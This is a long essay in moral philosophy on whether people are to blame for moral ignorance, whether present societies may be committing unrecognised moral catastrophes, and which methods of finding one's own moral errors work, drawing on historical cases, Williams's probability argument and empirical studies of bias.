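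Rosen's main example is a lord in ancient Sumer who buys and sells people. Everyone around him thinks it is bad to be a slave, but nobody thinks slave owners do anything wrong. He may be as reflective as anyone could reasonably expect, and Rosen thinks it would have taken a "moral genius" to recognize that slavery was wrong. Rosen says much the same of an American father in 1952 who saves for his sons' college but not for his daughters'.

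On this argument, Newton was probably blameless while he commanded slave ships. He could have known better, but to blame him we would need a moment when he knowingly refused to ask whether the trade was wrong, and his surviving journal and letters don't record one. Kopelev had such a moment, or something close to it, when his father accused him over dinner and he dimly sensed some truth in the accusation. But this happened after the winter when he helped seize the grain, so it can't make him blameworthy for those seizures.

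The argument has some odd results. It makes Patrick Henry, who bought slaves and admitted he could not justify it, more clearly to blame than Newton, who carried hundreds of people across the Atlantic in chains without thinking it wrong. Zimmerman even holds that Huckleberry Finn is blameworthy for protecting Jim, because Huck believed he was doing wrong.

### Doubt, avoidance and arrogance

The argument depends largely on treating every kind of ignorance alike. In *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?*, Harman (2011) describes Alice, who spoons a substance into Bob's coffee, thinking it equally likely to be sugar or cyanide. It is cyanide. Alice didn't know this, but she is plainly to blame for poisoning him. Developing a point made by Alexander Guerrero, Harman concludes that a false belief may excuse someone but uncertainty does not.

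Several people in the historical cases therefore cannot use this excuse. Philadelphia's Quaker leaders wrote in 1712 that slavery had been on their minds for many years, so some of them must have thought it might be wrong. Newton still could, because he believed that Providence had given him his occupation.

Many philosophers also reject the requirement in step 4 that the person be conscious of doing wrong, because it would let people escape blame by not thinking about what they were doing. Karl Kretschmer, the pharmacist who served with a killing unit, told his wife that he didn't want to think about the matter any further. Zimmerman replies that a belief someone is not thinking about plays no part in their reasons for acting. But Kretschmer's doubts seem to have influenced him even when he put them aside, because he was trying to avoid them.

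William FitzPatrick holds that people can be blamed for ignorance that comes from a vice such as arrogance, dismissiveness or laziness, provided they could reasonably have been expected to do better. *Vice, Blameworthiness and Cultural Ignorance* extends this approach to ignorance that a whole society shares. J. P. Mackey, the Canadian principal who believed that Indigenous people were natural liars, is a good example of dismissiveness. Neil Levy objects that someone like this doesn't regard his attitude as a vice, so he sees no reason to correct it. Mackey would have thought it sensible to ignore complaints from people he considered liars. This explains why he was hard to correct, but it is less convincing as an excuse, since an inspector could have checked many of the complaints in an afternoon.

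### Harman on failing to care

Harman herself thinks people have a moral duty to believe the moral truths that bear on their actions. She suggests that a false moral belief is blameworthy when it involves caring too little about what matters morally, such as other people's suffering. Caring about suffering is different from caring about morality itself, since someone may want very much to act rightly and still care little about the people he is hurting.

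Newton matches this description closely. He worried about a friend's lost faith, prayed for a more humane occupation, and recorded a dying woman in his journal as No. 47. He cared about acting rightly, but on Harman's view he was to blame because he cared too little about his captives, even though hardly anyone had told him the trade was wrong and he broke no rule of careful thinking.

Harman is more lenient about mistakes of fact. If a person blamelessly believes something false about the world, and a false moral belief follows from it, the moral belief need not show a lack of care. This would excuse a young surgeon who had learned from respected textbooks that newborns feel little pain.

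Arpaly tests whether a factual mistake is honest by asking whether the person would still have held the belief if they had cared enough about the right things. She describes a man who refused to believe that catcalls upset women because "there is no study that shows it". Another man asked him whether researchers also had to prove that men dislike being punched. The anaesthetist who told Jill Lawson that nobody had ever shown that premature babies have pain made a similar demand for proof. He had a better excuse, because authorities had been telling doctors this for decades. But someone who cared enough about the babies would presumably have wondered how anyone could show it, and whether anyone had tried.

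Critics think it is unfair to blame people for beliefs they could not reasonably have avoided. Harman accepts that some people are unlucky enough to grow up in circumstances that make them morally worse, but thinks they are still blameworthy.

Kopelev is harder for Harman to explain. He seems to have pitied the peasants throughout, and he helped take their food because he believed the party would bring peace and plenty to everyone. Harman could answer that anyone who thinks the hunger of a hundred villages is a small matter cares too little about those villages. But if holding that false belief is enough to show that he cared too little, a lack of care can't also explain why he held it.

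### Moody-Adams on not wanting to know

Michele Moody-Adams doubts that people in past societies were unable to see such wrongs. She thinks a culture cannot take away its members' ability to question it, because anyone who can understand the claim that slavery is permissible can also understand its denial. In her view, people's ignorance of these wrongs was usually affected, meaning they chose not to know better. That choice may involve no more than "refusing to consider whether some practice in which one participates might be wrong".

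*Willful Ignorance* (Wieland, 2016) describes four people: a torturer who calls one of his methods "the parrot's swing", a banker who insists on not hearing how the bank makes its profits, a mother who doesn't ask how her son can afford expensive presents, and a university administrator who refuses to investigate a complaint of harassment. Wieland points out that their motives differ. The banker wants to go on making money, the mother loves her son, and the administrator wants to protect a reputation. But knowing the truth would be inconvenient for all four.

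The administrator closely resembles Duncan Campbell Scott, who discouraged Bryce from reporting again on Canada's residential schools. Scott's department could surely have found out why the children were dying.

Newton's case is less clear. He blamed "inattention and interest", which is close to Moody-Adams's diagnosis. But nobody has found evidence that he avoided the question, and he may never have needed to. In James Konow's experiment, people who had taken more than half the money seem to have come to think such a division was fair. If Newton's income affected his beliefs in the same way, he was biased but had not chosen to be ignorant. Freedman argues in *Knowing Better* that such ignorance can still be blameworthy if the facts were easy to know, because other people suffer for the benefits it protects.

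Moody-Adams's general claim seems too strong. Levy replies that being able to imagine a world without slavery gives nobody a reason to take the idea seriously. Benson, in *Culture and Responsibility*, adds that Aristotle did examine the arguments for slavery, disagreed with the usual ones, and still concluded that some kinds of slavery were natural. Because of slavery itself, an aristocrat like Aristotle may also have had little chance to see evidence against it, such as what slaves were capable of. Benson also considers a Greek slave who grew up believing that slavery is legitimate. The slave hardly benefits from his ignorance, and it would be unfair to demand that he see through an institution that almost everyone around him regards as a fact of nature. Many people who condemned masturbation had no obvious motive for their mistake either.

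Newton can't easily use Benson's defence. He lived beside his captives for months and recorded their plots to escape, so the evidence was in front of him.

### Wolf on the ability to see

Susan Wolf thinks some people are unable to see what is wrong with their conduct. In her best-known example, a boy called JoJo grows up as the favourite son of a sadistic dictator. He admires his father, and as an adult he sends people to prison, torture or death on a whim. He acts on his own desires and approves of them on reflection. Wolf doubts that he is responsible, because his upbringing has left him unable to recognise and appreciate what is wrong with such acts. She says this is also partly true of slaveholders, Nazis and male chauvinists whose societies taught them mistaken values.

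Faraci and Shoemaker (2010), in *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility*, tested whether other people share this judgement. They asked students at an American university to rate JoJo's blameworthiness from 1 to 7, with thirty students reading each of three versions of the story. The average was 5.8 when the story left out his childhood and 4.77 when he had grown up with his father, cut off from the outside world. In the third version, he also spent a year abroad at twenty-one and saw rulers who treated their subjects well, and the average was 4.93, which was not reliably different from 4.77.

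The students thought a bad upbringing reduced JoJo's blame, but nobody who read Wolf's version thought it removed all of it. A survey can't settle whether they were right, and groups of thirty may have been too small to show what difference the year abroad made. Faraci and Shoemaker also argue, independently of the survey, that someone who doesn't know torture is wrong may still be able to learn it.

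Newton eventually learned that the slave trade was wrong. This doesn't prove he could have seen it in 1750, because he may have needed friends and books he didn't yet have. But it suggests that his upbringing had not permanently damaged his judgement. He had plenty of moral training but didn't apply it to his work.

Wolf's account fits many Nazis badly. Arpaly points out that most who committed war crimes had not grown up as Nazis. They had gone to church, received the same education as people who never joined the movement, and in many cases argued about politics with people who disagreed. Johann Paul Kremer was fifty-eight when he arrived at Auschwitz. He called a gassing the most horrible of all horrors, and a few months later he complained bitterly about an injustice to himself. The account fits Felix Landau slightly better, since he had joined a Nazi youth organisation at fifteen, but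 even he wondered what his victims were thinking as they dug their graves.

A more moderate view is that blame comes in degrees and depends on how hard it was to do better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* attributes a view of this kind to Gunnar Björnsson, who thinks an ancient slaveholder is less blameworthy than a modern one because ancient society made it harder to show proper concern for slaves. This view seems the most plausible. It allows us to blame a Quaker who bought a slave in 1757 more than one who did so in 1700, without deciding whether the earlier buyer was wholly innocent. It also explains why Newton deserves less blame than Scott, who had Bryce's figures and had heard him object.

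### Blame and correctability

Even if the regress argument succeeds, it shows only that people were not to blame for their errors, not that they could not have discovered them. Rosen illustrates this by supposing that Ed, the trespasser, unknowingly has a detailed map of the property lines in his backpack. He could learn that he is trespassing just by opening the bag. But he has no reason to think the map is there, so he is not to blame for failing to look or for his ignorance.

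The doctors who operated on newborns were in a similar position. Many had a reasonable excuse in what their textbooks and teachers had told them. Yet one small trial was enough to cast serious doubt on the usual practice, and doctors could have refuted the argument about immature nerves years earlier without any trial. The truth was much harder for the Sumerian lord to find. Rosen compares moral truths of this kind to Fermat's Last Theorem, a statement about whole numbers that anyone could in principle have proved but that defeated mathematicians for centuries. A person can also be blameworthy but hard to correct. Himmler deserves as much blame as anyone, but there is little sign that evidence or argument would have changed his mind about whose lives mattered.

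An excuse doesn't cancel what a person owes those they have wronged. Rosen thinks the father who neglected his daughters' education has a good defence, but that it would be unseemly for him to use it when they reproach him. He should apologise and make amends if he can. Canada likewise owed its former pupils an apology and compensation, however sincere the teachers had been.

People who want to find their own errors can leave the question of blame open and ask what would have led someone in Newton's position to examine what he was doing. He had the equivalent of Ed's map, since he had read the command to treat others as he would wish to be treated many times before he printed it on the title page of his pamphlet. But he lacked someone he respected to ask him whether it applied to the enslaved people on his ship, the way Quaker meetings came to ask their members about buying slaves.

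## Whether present societies are making errors of the same kind

John Newton had the evidence in front of him for four years without asking whether his trade was wrong. Williams argues that people in liberal Western societies today, especially the United States, are probably overlooking something just as serious, though he does not identify what it is.

He sets three strict conditions for a moral catastrophe. The harm must be closer to death or slavery than to insult or inconvenience. It must also be large in scale, so a single wrongful execution would not qualify. Finally, many people must share responsibility for it. In his view, responsibility for slavery fell on slaveholders, people who bought what slaves produced, and people who did too little to oppose it.

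A society could be free of moral catastrophes in this sense and still be doing grave wrongs that it does not see. In looking for possible present-day catastrophes, Williams considers practices that might victimise about a million people a year or do something comparably bad. The Ukrainian famine was on that scale, but Canada's residential schools were not, and few people outside medicine knew how surgeons operated on newborns.

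### The argument from past societies

Williams first argues from history. He doubts that readers can name a society other than our own that did not oppress people for their race, sex or religion, fight needless wars, exploit foreigners or routinely allow torture. Many members of these societies sincerely thought they were in the right. The Romans considered themselves civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, yet they crucified people and owned slaves. Williams thinks we are in much the same position, because we know how much our values have improved but not how much more they need to improve.

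Williams doubts that ours is the generation that gets everything right, though some generation may eventually do so. He argues that such a generation will most likely have parents who got nearly everything right, whereas his own parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted.

Philosophers of science have long debated a similar argument, that current theories are probably false because most past ones were. Roush, in *Optimism about the Pessimistic Induction*, replies that past failures count against us only if we resemble our predecessors in the relevant way. If a cook burned nine cakes by guessing the baking time, we can't infer much about a tenth baked with a timer. Scientists now use different methods, and Roush thinks the pessimist must show that the difference doesn't matter.

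Present societies also have some safeguards against moral error that most past ones lacked. People can criticise a practice in print without permission from a body like the Quaker Overseers of the Press, and many more of the people a practice harms can vote, sue or testify. In the historical cases, the wrongdoers usually discounted the people who objected, so giving those people legal standing should prevent some errors.

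But Canada, Britain and the United States had elections and a free press when surgeons were operating on newborns without adequate pain relief, and Canada's last residential schools closed only in the late 1990s. Votes and lawsuits do least for those who can't use them, such as infants, animals and people not yet born. They also don't make people less biased, and James Konow's experiment suggests that a few dollars can still change someone's idea of fairness.

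We have much more information than people in the past did, but this may not protect us from moral errors like theirs. *A summary of Nicholas Beckstead's writing on Bayesian Ethics* reports several of the philosopher's reasons. He argues that emotions produce our moral judgements and we justify them afterwards, so further information may not change them much. We may also have failed to discover some of the information that matters, or to take in what we have discovered. Doctors, for example, failed to take in a fact about adult nerves, in print by 1975, that undermined their argument from myelin.

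However, the historical evidence is weaker than it looks. Societies learned slavery and conquest from each other, so hundreds of generations do not amount to hundreds of independent tests. Few societies have had equal voting rights and a free press, and none has had them for long. The most relevant sample is therefore small, although the errors in it are still worrying.

*Moral Catastrophes and Progress* (2020) points out that moral progress gives reason for both concern and reassurance about the present. Slavery, genocidal war and torture as a punishment have become much less common, which the philosopher Michael Huemer takes as a sign that people are adopting objectively better values. If we are still improving, we probably still have catastrophes to recognise. The errors that remain might be smaller, though, so we have less reason to expect one as bad as slavery. But modern states and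 industries affect so many lives that even a lesser error could have an enormous number of victims.

### The argument from the many ways to be wrong

Williams then asks readers to imagine that all their favourite political causes have triumphed. He thinks a catastrophe would probably still be taking place, because a society can go wrong in so many ways. It may be mistaken about who matters morally, what harms them, what promises require, how to balance people's interests, how to respond to injustice, whom it must help, or what it owes future generations. His examples range from the neglect of more than a billion desperately poor or oppressed people to couples who break their wedding vows by divorcing. He also raises the possibility, which few people have considered, that every human brain contains a second conscious mind that the dominant half keeps in subjection.

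Suppose we are 95 per cent confident, for each of fifteen practices, that it is not catastrophic. Suppose also that they are independent, meaning that learning the truth about one would not change our confidence about the others. The chance that none is catastrophic is then 0.95 to the power of 15, or about 46 per cent. So there is about a 54 per cent chance that at least one is catastrophic, even though we are confident about each.

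The result changes a great deal with the numbers:

| Confidence in each practice | Chance that none of 15 is catastrophic | Chance that none of 30 is catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 21% | 4% |
| 95% | 46% | 21% |
| 99% | 86% | 74% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% |

Williams calls his figures very conservative, because he thinks a full list would have far more than fifteen items and that some of them deserve much more than a 5 per cent chance. But someone who gives each item only a 1 per cent chance would need a list of sixty-nine before a catastrophe became more likely than not.

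The assumption of independence matters too. Our moral beliefs come from the same upbringing and habits of thought, so one flaw could make us wrong about many practices at once. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that our moral thinking is badly unreliable. If it is, each practice has a 41 per cent chance of being catastrophic, and if it isn't, each has a 1 per cent chance. Each practice still has a 5 per cent chance overall, but the chance that at least one of the fifteen is catastrophic drops from 54 to 23 per cent, because the errors would tend to occur together. If either all fifteen were catastrophic or none were, the chance would be 5 per cent.

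The chance of at least one catastrophe is higher if some errors exclude each other. Williams mentions, for example, that we can't be punishing criminals both too harshly and too leniently. But if the fifteen errors consisted of seven such pairs and one left over, the chance would rise only from 54 to 55 per cent. It would reach 75 per cent if every error ruled out all the others, but an error about divorce, for example, does not rule out one about prisons.

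The 5 per cent is an illustration, and Williams gives no evidence for it. To estimate the real figure, someone would have to collect practices that past societies felt about 95 per cent sure of and count how many were catastrophic. Without such a count, people have to guess, and they guess inconsistently about unlikely events. A person might put the overall chance of a hidden catastrophe at 10 per cent and then, when shown the list of fifteen, give each item 5 per cent because that sounds small. If the items are independent, these answers conflict, but the arithmetic doesn't show which one to change. The person could raise the overall figure, or keep it at 10 per cent and lower each item to about 0.7 per cent.

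The 5 per cent figure is also harder to defend when readers are asked to set their own causes aside, because the practices that remain are mostly ones they find acceptable. Many people will think the chance that divorce is morally comparable to the Holocaust is far below 5 per cent. The argument works better against complacency. To be 95 per cent sure that none of fifteen independent practices is catastrophic, a person has to be about 99.7 per cent sure that each one is not. Few people have examined prisons, abortion, farming and foreign aid carefully enough to justify that.

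### What an anti-realist can accept

Williams assumes moral realism, but anti-realists can accept much of his argument. The doctors who operated on newborns fell short of their own standards because they were wrong about the facts, and a present society could do the same whether or not moral realism is true.

Errors of principle are a harder case, because some philosophers think morality depends on what people would want under ideal conditions. *A summary of Nicholas Beckstead's writing on Bayesian Ethics* notes that, on this view, moral error was probably much rarer in the past than it seems. A conqueror who would still favour conquest after perfect reflection would have made no mistake, so history is weaker evidence that we are making mistakes ourselves.

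Andy Egan argues that expressivists can't coherently suspect themselves of an error that no improvement would lead them to correct. Ridge (2015), in *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken*, argues that they can. On his account, "I might be mistaken" means roughly that any acceptable standard of evidence would permit the opposite belief. A person can accept this about her belief and still predict that no improvement would make her give it up. Ridge thinks Egan confused what could happen with what would happen. If Ridge is right, an expressivist can share Williams's worry, though she still has to explain what it means to be 95 per cent confident in an attitude.

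### Practices that recent writers name

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people trying to do the most good, defends Williams's paper and lists twelve possible present-day atrocities. They are factory farming, the suffering of wild animals, neglect of foreigners, neglect of future generations, abortion, mass incarceration, declining birth rates, natural deaths of fetuses, the slaughter of animals, secularism that sends people to hell, the destruction of nature, and having children. The author deliberately drew on opposing outlooks and believes that only some of the twelve are real atrocities. The author also worries that people may be creating vast numbers of digital minds whose interests matter.

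Williams explains how the treatment of animals could be a catastrophe. If pigs are a hundredth as conscious as humans, and the wrongness of killing is proportional to consciousness, then slaughtering a hundred million pigs a year in the United States is as bad as killing a million people. If pigs instead meet a threshold for having rights, it is as bad as killing a hundred million people. People who think only humans have moral standing would put the equivalent number of human deaths at zero. Others think animals matter but that eating them is acceptable if farmers treat them well. Many Americans told YouGov that the morality of eating animals depends partly on clean living conditions and humane slaughter, and only 7 per cent called themselves vegetarian.

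Opponents of abortion argue that it is wrong to kill an unconscious person who would wake up if left alone, and that the same reasoning protects an embryo. If fetuses have the same right to life as other people, Williams wrote in 2015, the United States had tolerated the equivalent of about a million murders a year for four decades. Defenders of abortion can answer that the unconscious person already has a life to return to, while an early embryo has never been conscious. If they are right, the error may instead be teaching women that they must continue unwanted pregnancies. Williams points out that about a million American women a year become pregnant by accident and raise the child, often disrupting their education or career. If their culture has wrongly taught them that they must do this, it bears responsibility for what they lose.

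Evans and Corichi (2026), in *What Do Americans Consider Immoral?*, found that Republicans and Democrats differ sharply over whether abortion, homosexuality and the death penalty are wrong. If one of these is a moral catastrophe, millions of people have already noticed it but failed to persuade the rest, as the antislavery Quakers did for seventy years.

### What people expect their descendants to condemn

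In January 2022, YouGov (2022) asked 50,973 American adults whether they held any views that were acceptable now but would become unacceptable to society within their lifetime. Their answers split three ways, with none above 41 per cent.

Polish researchers put a similar question to sixty futurists from around the world for the Millennium Project's *How will we disgust our descendants?* (2023). The futurists predicted that by 2123 people would find it unthinkable that their ancestors had to work for a living, ate meat from brutally slaughtered animals and gave nature no legal rights. They thought borders and the slow response to climate change might also be controversial. The researchers collected 434 answers and were particularly interested in surprising ones, so the survey shows what some imaginative people think possible, not what most people expect.

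Opinion polls offer another way to guess. The Institute for Futures Studies' *New scientific model can predict moral and political development* describes a model that uses the kinds of argument people make for moral opinions to predict which opinions will gain support. Its creators compared its predictions with more than forty years of polling. Assuming that a trend will continue is riskier. Americans became more permissive about sex and marriage over a quarter of a century, but Gallup reports that this shift seems to have stopped. According to The Washington Times (2026), moral acceptance of pornography, birth control and LGBTQ relationships has fallen by 9 percentage points since 2022.

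Even an accurate forecast of moral opinion would not show who was right. Rini (2015) expects some minority causes, perhaps vegetarianism, to gain almost universal support, and others to fade as the temperance movement did. Philosophers disagree about whether such future changes in opinion should affect what we think now. John Danaher and Jeroen Hopster describe eight possible responses in *The normative significance of future moral revolutions* without endorsing any.

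### Preparing for an error nobody has found

Williams thinks hedging against a single moral risk makes sense, but that a society can't protect itself against all such risks this way. Someone who is unsure whether animals matter can stop eating them, just as a driver who is unsure about having enough petrol can stop and fill the tank. But a country may be fighting too many foreign wars, or it may be failing to rescue people from tyrants, and no policy is safe against both errors. Money spent on protecting the environment can't also feed the hungry. A society also can't hedge against errors that nobody has thought of.

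Williams therefore recommends preparing for errors in general. Whatever the catastrophe is, people will have to recognise it and then change what they do. Recognising it takes factual as well as moral knowledge. A philosopher might know that it is wrong to kill conscious beings, a scientist that dolphins are conscious, and an engineer how to make nets that don't harm them. Dolphins would go on dying until somebody combined this knowledge and persuaded the fishermen or a legislature. He thinks speeding up such discoveries could justify sacrifices as large as those of a war.

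To change quickly, a society also needs savings and laws it can revise. Williams recommends sunset clauses, which end a policy automatically unless legislators choose to renew it. His example of what to avoid is the Corwin Amendment to the US Constitution, which Congress passed in 1861, as southern states were seceding, in the hope of preventing a civil war. If the states had ratified it, the federal government could not have abolished slavery, and no later amendment could have changed that. Williams thinks even slavery's defenders should have realised they might be wrong and refused to make the policy permanent.

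In *Are we in the midst of an ongoing moral catastrophe?* (2019), Danaher objects that if we could be wrong about almost anything, we could be wrong about these remedies too. Moral revolutionaries have seized power and led their societies into disaster, and constitutions entrench some values partly to prevent this. Lev Kopelev thought he was watching moral progress when Stalin's government transformed the Ukrainian countryside in a few years. Williams is right about the Corwin Amendment, which would have stopped people from ending a harm. But the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery in 1865, is also very hard to repeal, and few people would want to make it easier, since it stops people from starting a harm. A sensible constitution would make serious harms hard to begin and easy to end, although people will disagree about what counts as a harm.

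Williams lists drastic measures worth considering if there were reason to believe they would speed up progress. People might accept more austere lives, and less privacy so that researchers could collect more data. Schools might concentrate on the most talented children. Doctors might concentrate on keeping people productive, and do less to prolong the lives or ease the suffering of the old and dying. He admits that such measures might need reversing one day, but thinks they may be justified in the short run.

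This admission weakens his case more than he allows. A later government could restore people's privacy but could not help patients who had already died in pain. Each drastic measure would also add a possible catastrophe to his list. Danaher suggests judging reforms by the moral beliefs we are surest of, such as the importance of reducing suffering, and neglecting the dying would clearly fail that test. Kopelev, too, accepted definite harm to the people in front of him for a future benefit he could not verify. Williams asks for evidence first, but it is hard to see how anyone could show that a particular sacrifice would reveal an unknown error sooner.

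Some discoveries in the historical cases, such as those from Kanwaljeet Anand's first trial and Peter Bryce's questions to school principals, required very few resources. Similar inquiries would be worth making even if Williams has greatly overestimated the chance of a catastrophe.

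## Which methods of finding one's own errors work

People notice bias in others much more readily than in themselves. Psychologists call this the bias blind spot, and it makes honest introspection a poor way to find one's own errors. Pronin, Lin and Ross, in *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), described eight biases to a class of Stanford students, such as taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances. On a nine-point scale, the students rated their own susceptibility at 5.31 on average and the average American's at 6.75. They may have been less biased than most Americans, but the following year's students also thought themselves less biased than their classmates. They claimed no such advantage for procrastination or fear of public speaking, which are hard to miss in oneself.

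Telling people about a bias did not help much. In another of the studies, 79 of 91 students rated themselves better than the average Stanford student on traits such as objectivity and selfishness. They then read that 70 to 80 per cent of people do this. Only 24 per cent of the 79 conceded that an objective measure would rate them less favourably, while 13 per cent thought they had been too modest. Some were better than average, so not every denial was a mistake, but they can't nearly all have been right. Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues repeated two of the original studies with 969 people in Hong Kong and the United States and again found a large gap between how people rated themselves and how they rated others (*Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings*, 2021).

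Pronin (2007), in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, offers two main explanations, besides vanity, for why people overlook their own bias. People who wonder whether they are biased search their own thoughts, but bias usually works outside awareness, so they find nothing. They also assume that they see things as they are, and conclude that anyone who disagrees must be biased. When John Newton searched his conscience, for example, he noticed his blasphemy but not the wrong he did in the slave trade.

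Most people also think well of their own morals. An essay by the psychologist David Myers, reprinted in the Constructive Dialogue Institute's *Judging Others and Judging Ourselves* (2020), cites a national survey in which half the respondents rated their own morals and values at least 90 out of 100. It also quotes the legal scholar Robert George, who asks students what they would have thought of slavery if they had been white Southerners before abolition. They all say they would have been abolitionists. George calls this nonsense and asks what they have done lately that was equally unpopular with their peers.

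Even people who accept that they are biased may not act differently. *Why Antibias Interventions (Need Not) Fail* (Schmader, Dennehy and Baron, 2022) describes a field study in which employees of a large firm watched an hour-long video about bias. They became more likely to call gender bias a problem and to say they would support efforts against it. But when they later had a chance to mentor new employees or nominate colleagues for recognition, they did no more for women than employees who watched a video on another subject. A better method has to use something outside a person's own impressions and intentions.

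### Reasoning as if one could be anybody

The philosopher John Rawls suggested choosing the principles of a just society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing whether one would be rich or poor, healthy or ill. Someone who doesn't know which position they will occupy can't favour their own.

In *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) tested whether people judge moral dilemmas differently after imagining that they could be anyone affected. One case was the footbridge dilemma, in which pushing one person in front of a runaway trolley would save five others. Participants first imagined having an equal chance of being any of the six, so that pushing would give them a five in six chance of living, and not pushing one in six. They then judged the ordinary version of the case, and were more likely to approve of pushing than people who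 had not done the exercise. The exercise also made people more likely to choose the more effective of two charities when real money was at stake.

The effect could have come from doing arithmetic about lives, so the researchers ran a control experiment about a driverless car that could kill either its passenger or nine pedestrians. Some participants imagined a one in ten chance of being the passenger, which is impartial. Others imagined a nine in ten chance, which takes as much arithmetic but is not impartial. The impartial version did more to make people favour saving the nine.

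In *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias* (2021), Huang, Bernhard and colleagues asked people during the COVID-19 pandemic whether it was acceptable to give a hospital's last ventilator to a 25-year-old rather than a 65-year-old who had arrived moments earlier. Whoever received it would live to eighty. Among participants aged sixty or over, 33 per cent of those who judged the case directly accepted giving it to the younger patient, compared with 62 per cent of those who had first imagined an equal chance of being either patient. The exercise made little difference to participants under thirty-one, who had less to gain from favouring the old. The 62 per cent figure comes from only 37 older people, because the researchers excluded anyone who failed a comprehension question. When they included everyone, it was 55 per cent.

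This is good evidence that the exercise reduces self-interest, but removing a bias doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Greene, Huang and Bazerman argue in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good* that the results support consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends on its consequences. But participants in the exercise have to decide what would serve their own interests if they didn't know who they were. That gives them no reason to consider whether the man on the footbridge has a right not to be pushed, so it is unsurprising that they count lives.

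Someone with an equal chance of being any person aboard a slave ship with two hundred captives and a small crew would probably be in irons. If Newton had reasoned this way, he could hardly have gone on thinking of himself as a gaoler with a dull job. But he would first have had to see the captives as people he might have been, and his failure to do so was much of the problem. Impartial reasoning can also lead to a terrible conclusion if it starts from a false belief. The exercise might have made Lev Kopelev more confident, because he believed that seizing grain would bring peace and plenty to all mankind. Someone who believed that and might turn out to be anybody, now or in the future, would have good reason to favour the seizures.

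Institutions can use a simpler version of the veil. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases*, which draws on Rawls, discusses keeping potentially biasing information from decision-makers. An examiner who marks papers without seeing the names can't favour friends. He gives up information that would help him to be unfair, whereas wilful ignorance means avoiding information that would show him he was being unfair.

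### Teaching ethics and practising it

Moral arguments can change what people do, at least slightly and for a while. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer divided 1,332 students at a Californian university into two groups. One group read an article against eating meat, discussed it for fifty minutes and could watch a video about factory farming. The other had an equivalent session on charitable giving. The researchers then examined receipts for 13,642 purchases at campus restaurants. The share of larger purchases that contained meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the meat group and stayed at 52 per cent in the charity group.

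Cokelet and Singer had expected students to buy less meat, but Schwitzgebel had expected no detectable difference, so wishful thinking is a less likely explanation than usual. However, all the teaching assistants who led the meat discussions in the first study were vegetarians, and students may have been responding to them or to the video. The second study, reported in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023), therefore used teaching assistants with varied diets and showed the video to only half the students. Meat fell from 51 to 42 per cent of larger purchases, though the researchers had receipts for only 113 of the students they taught.

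The effect may not last. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe a study of economics students who heard about the climate and health effects of meat. Meat fell from about 58 to 54 per cent of their purchases, then returned to roughly the old level by the end of the academic year. *Educational Presentations Reduce Meat Consumption Across Two Universities* (Hankins, Balhatchet and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 20 per cent of students who had watched a video on the environment or on animal farming chose a plant-based meal for a formal dinner, compared with none who had watched an unrelated video. This result covers a single meal, so it doesn't show whether the effect lasts.

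In all these studies, the teachers had already decided which practice was wrong, so the studies tested whether students would act on an argument, not whether they could find an error their teachers shared. A good lecturer can also persuade people of something false. In the 1920s, hundreds of American colleges taught eugenics, the project of improving humanity by controlling who had children.

Studying ethics does not seem to reliably make people behave better. *The Behavior of Ethicists* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) compared professional ethicists with other philosophers by combining seventeen measures of everyday conduct, including voting, answering students' emails, donating blood, and leaving rubbish behind at conferences. Ethicists fell short of the supposed standard in 20.8 per cent of observations and other philosophers in 21.1 per cent. These were mostly minor matters, and some of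 the standards are debatable, so ethicists might still do better when a great deal is at stake. But Schwitzgebel and colleagues also report that ethicists in 1930s Germany were no less likely than other professors to join the Nazi party.

Ethicists did hold stricter opinions. Sixty per cent thought it morally bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 19 per cent of professors outside philosophy, yet 37 per cent of the ethicists had eaten some at their last evening meal. These figures alone don't prove inconsistency, because the meat-eaters could all have been among the 40 per cent who did not think it bad. But Schwitzgebel and Rust found that ethicists lived by their stated principles no more consistently than other professors. So ethical study may help people to see a wrong without helping them to stop, as Patrick Henry saw that slavery was wrong but kept his slaves.

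### Asking instead of imagining

Someone who tries to correct a moral blind spot by imagining another person's point of view may misjudge what that person thinks. Tal Eyal, Mary Steffel and Nicholas Epley ran twenty-five experiments for *Perspective Mistaking* (2018). They told some participants to put themselves in another person's place, then tested how well they could read emotions, spot lies or predict a partner's opinions. The instruction did not improve accuracy and if anything slightly reduced it, though it sometimes made people more confident. In the last experiment, people predicted their partners' opinions much better after talking with them.

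That result is not surprising, since people who ask for an opinion usually hear it. But people who want to be kind often don't ask. Albert Southard, the residential school principal, could have asked Indigenous people why they opposed the department's policy, but instead he took their opposition as a reason not to let his pupils have a student council.

In *The Role of Empathy in Moral Inquiry*, Kidder (2021) describes how imagination can also make an error harder to notice. People empathise more easily with those who resemble them and already share their view of a problem, and they then take this empathy as evidence that they are right. The same problem affects Jonathan Bennett's proposal to let sympathy test one's principles. Kidder thinks people can correct the bias by seeking unfamiliar experiences and by talking to those whose lives differ from their own. Direct experience is often impossible.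 A white person, for example, can't experience the racism that black people face, and so has to learn about it largely by listening.

Asking has limits too. Newborn babies and animals can't answer, and captives may not dare to. People who grew up under an injustice may accept it, like the Greek slave Benson imagined. The person asking also has to believe the answer. J. P. Mackey, who thought Indigenous people were natural liars, was not prepared to. People who control someone else's food or freedom should probably have somebody independent do the asking.

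### Appiah's three signs

Someone with no particular error in mind needs help deciding where to look. In an article for the Washington Post in September 2010, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah suggested three signs that future generations will condemn a practice:

- People have already heard the arguments against it.
- Its defenders tend not to offer moral counterarguments, and appeal instead to tradition, human nature or necessity.
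- Its supporters avoid facts that might force them to face the evils in which they take part.

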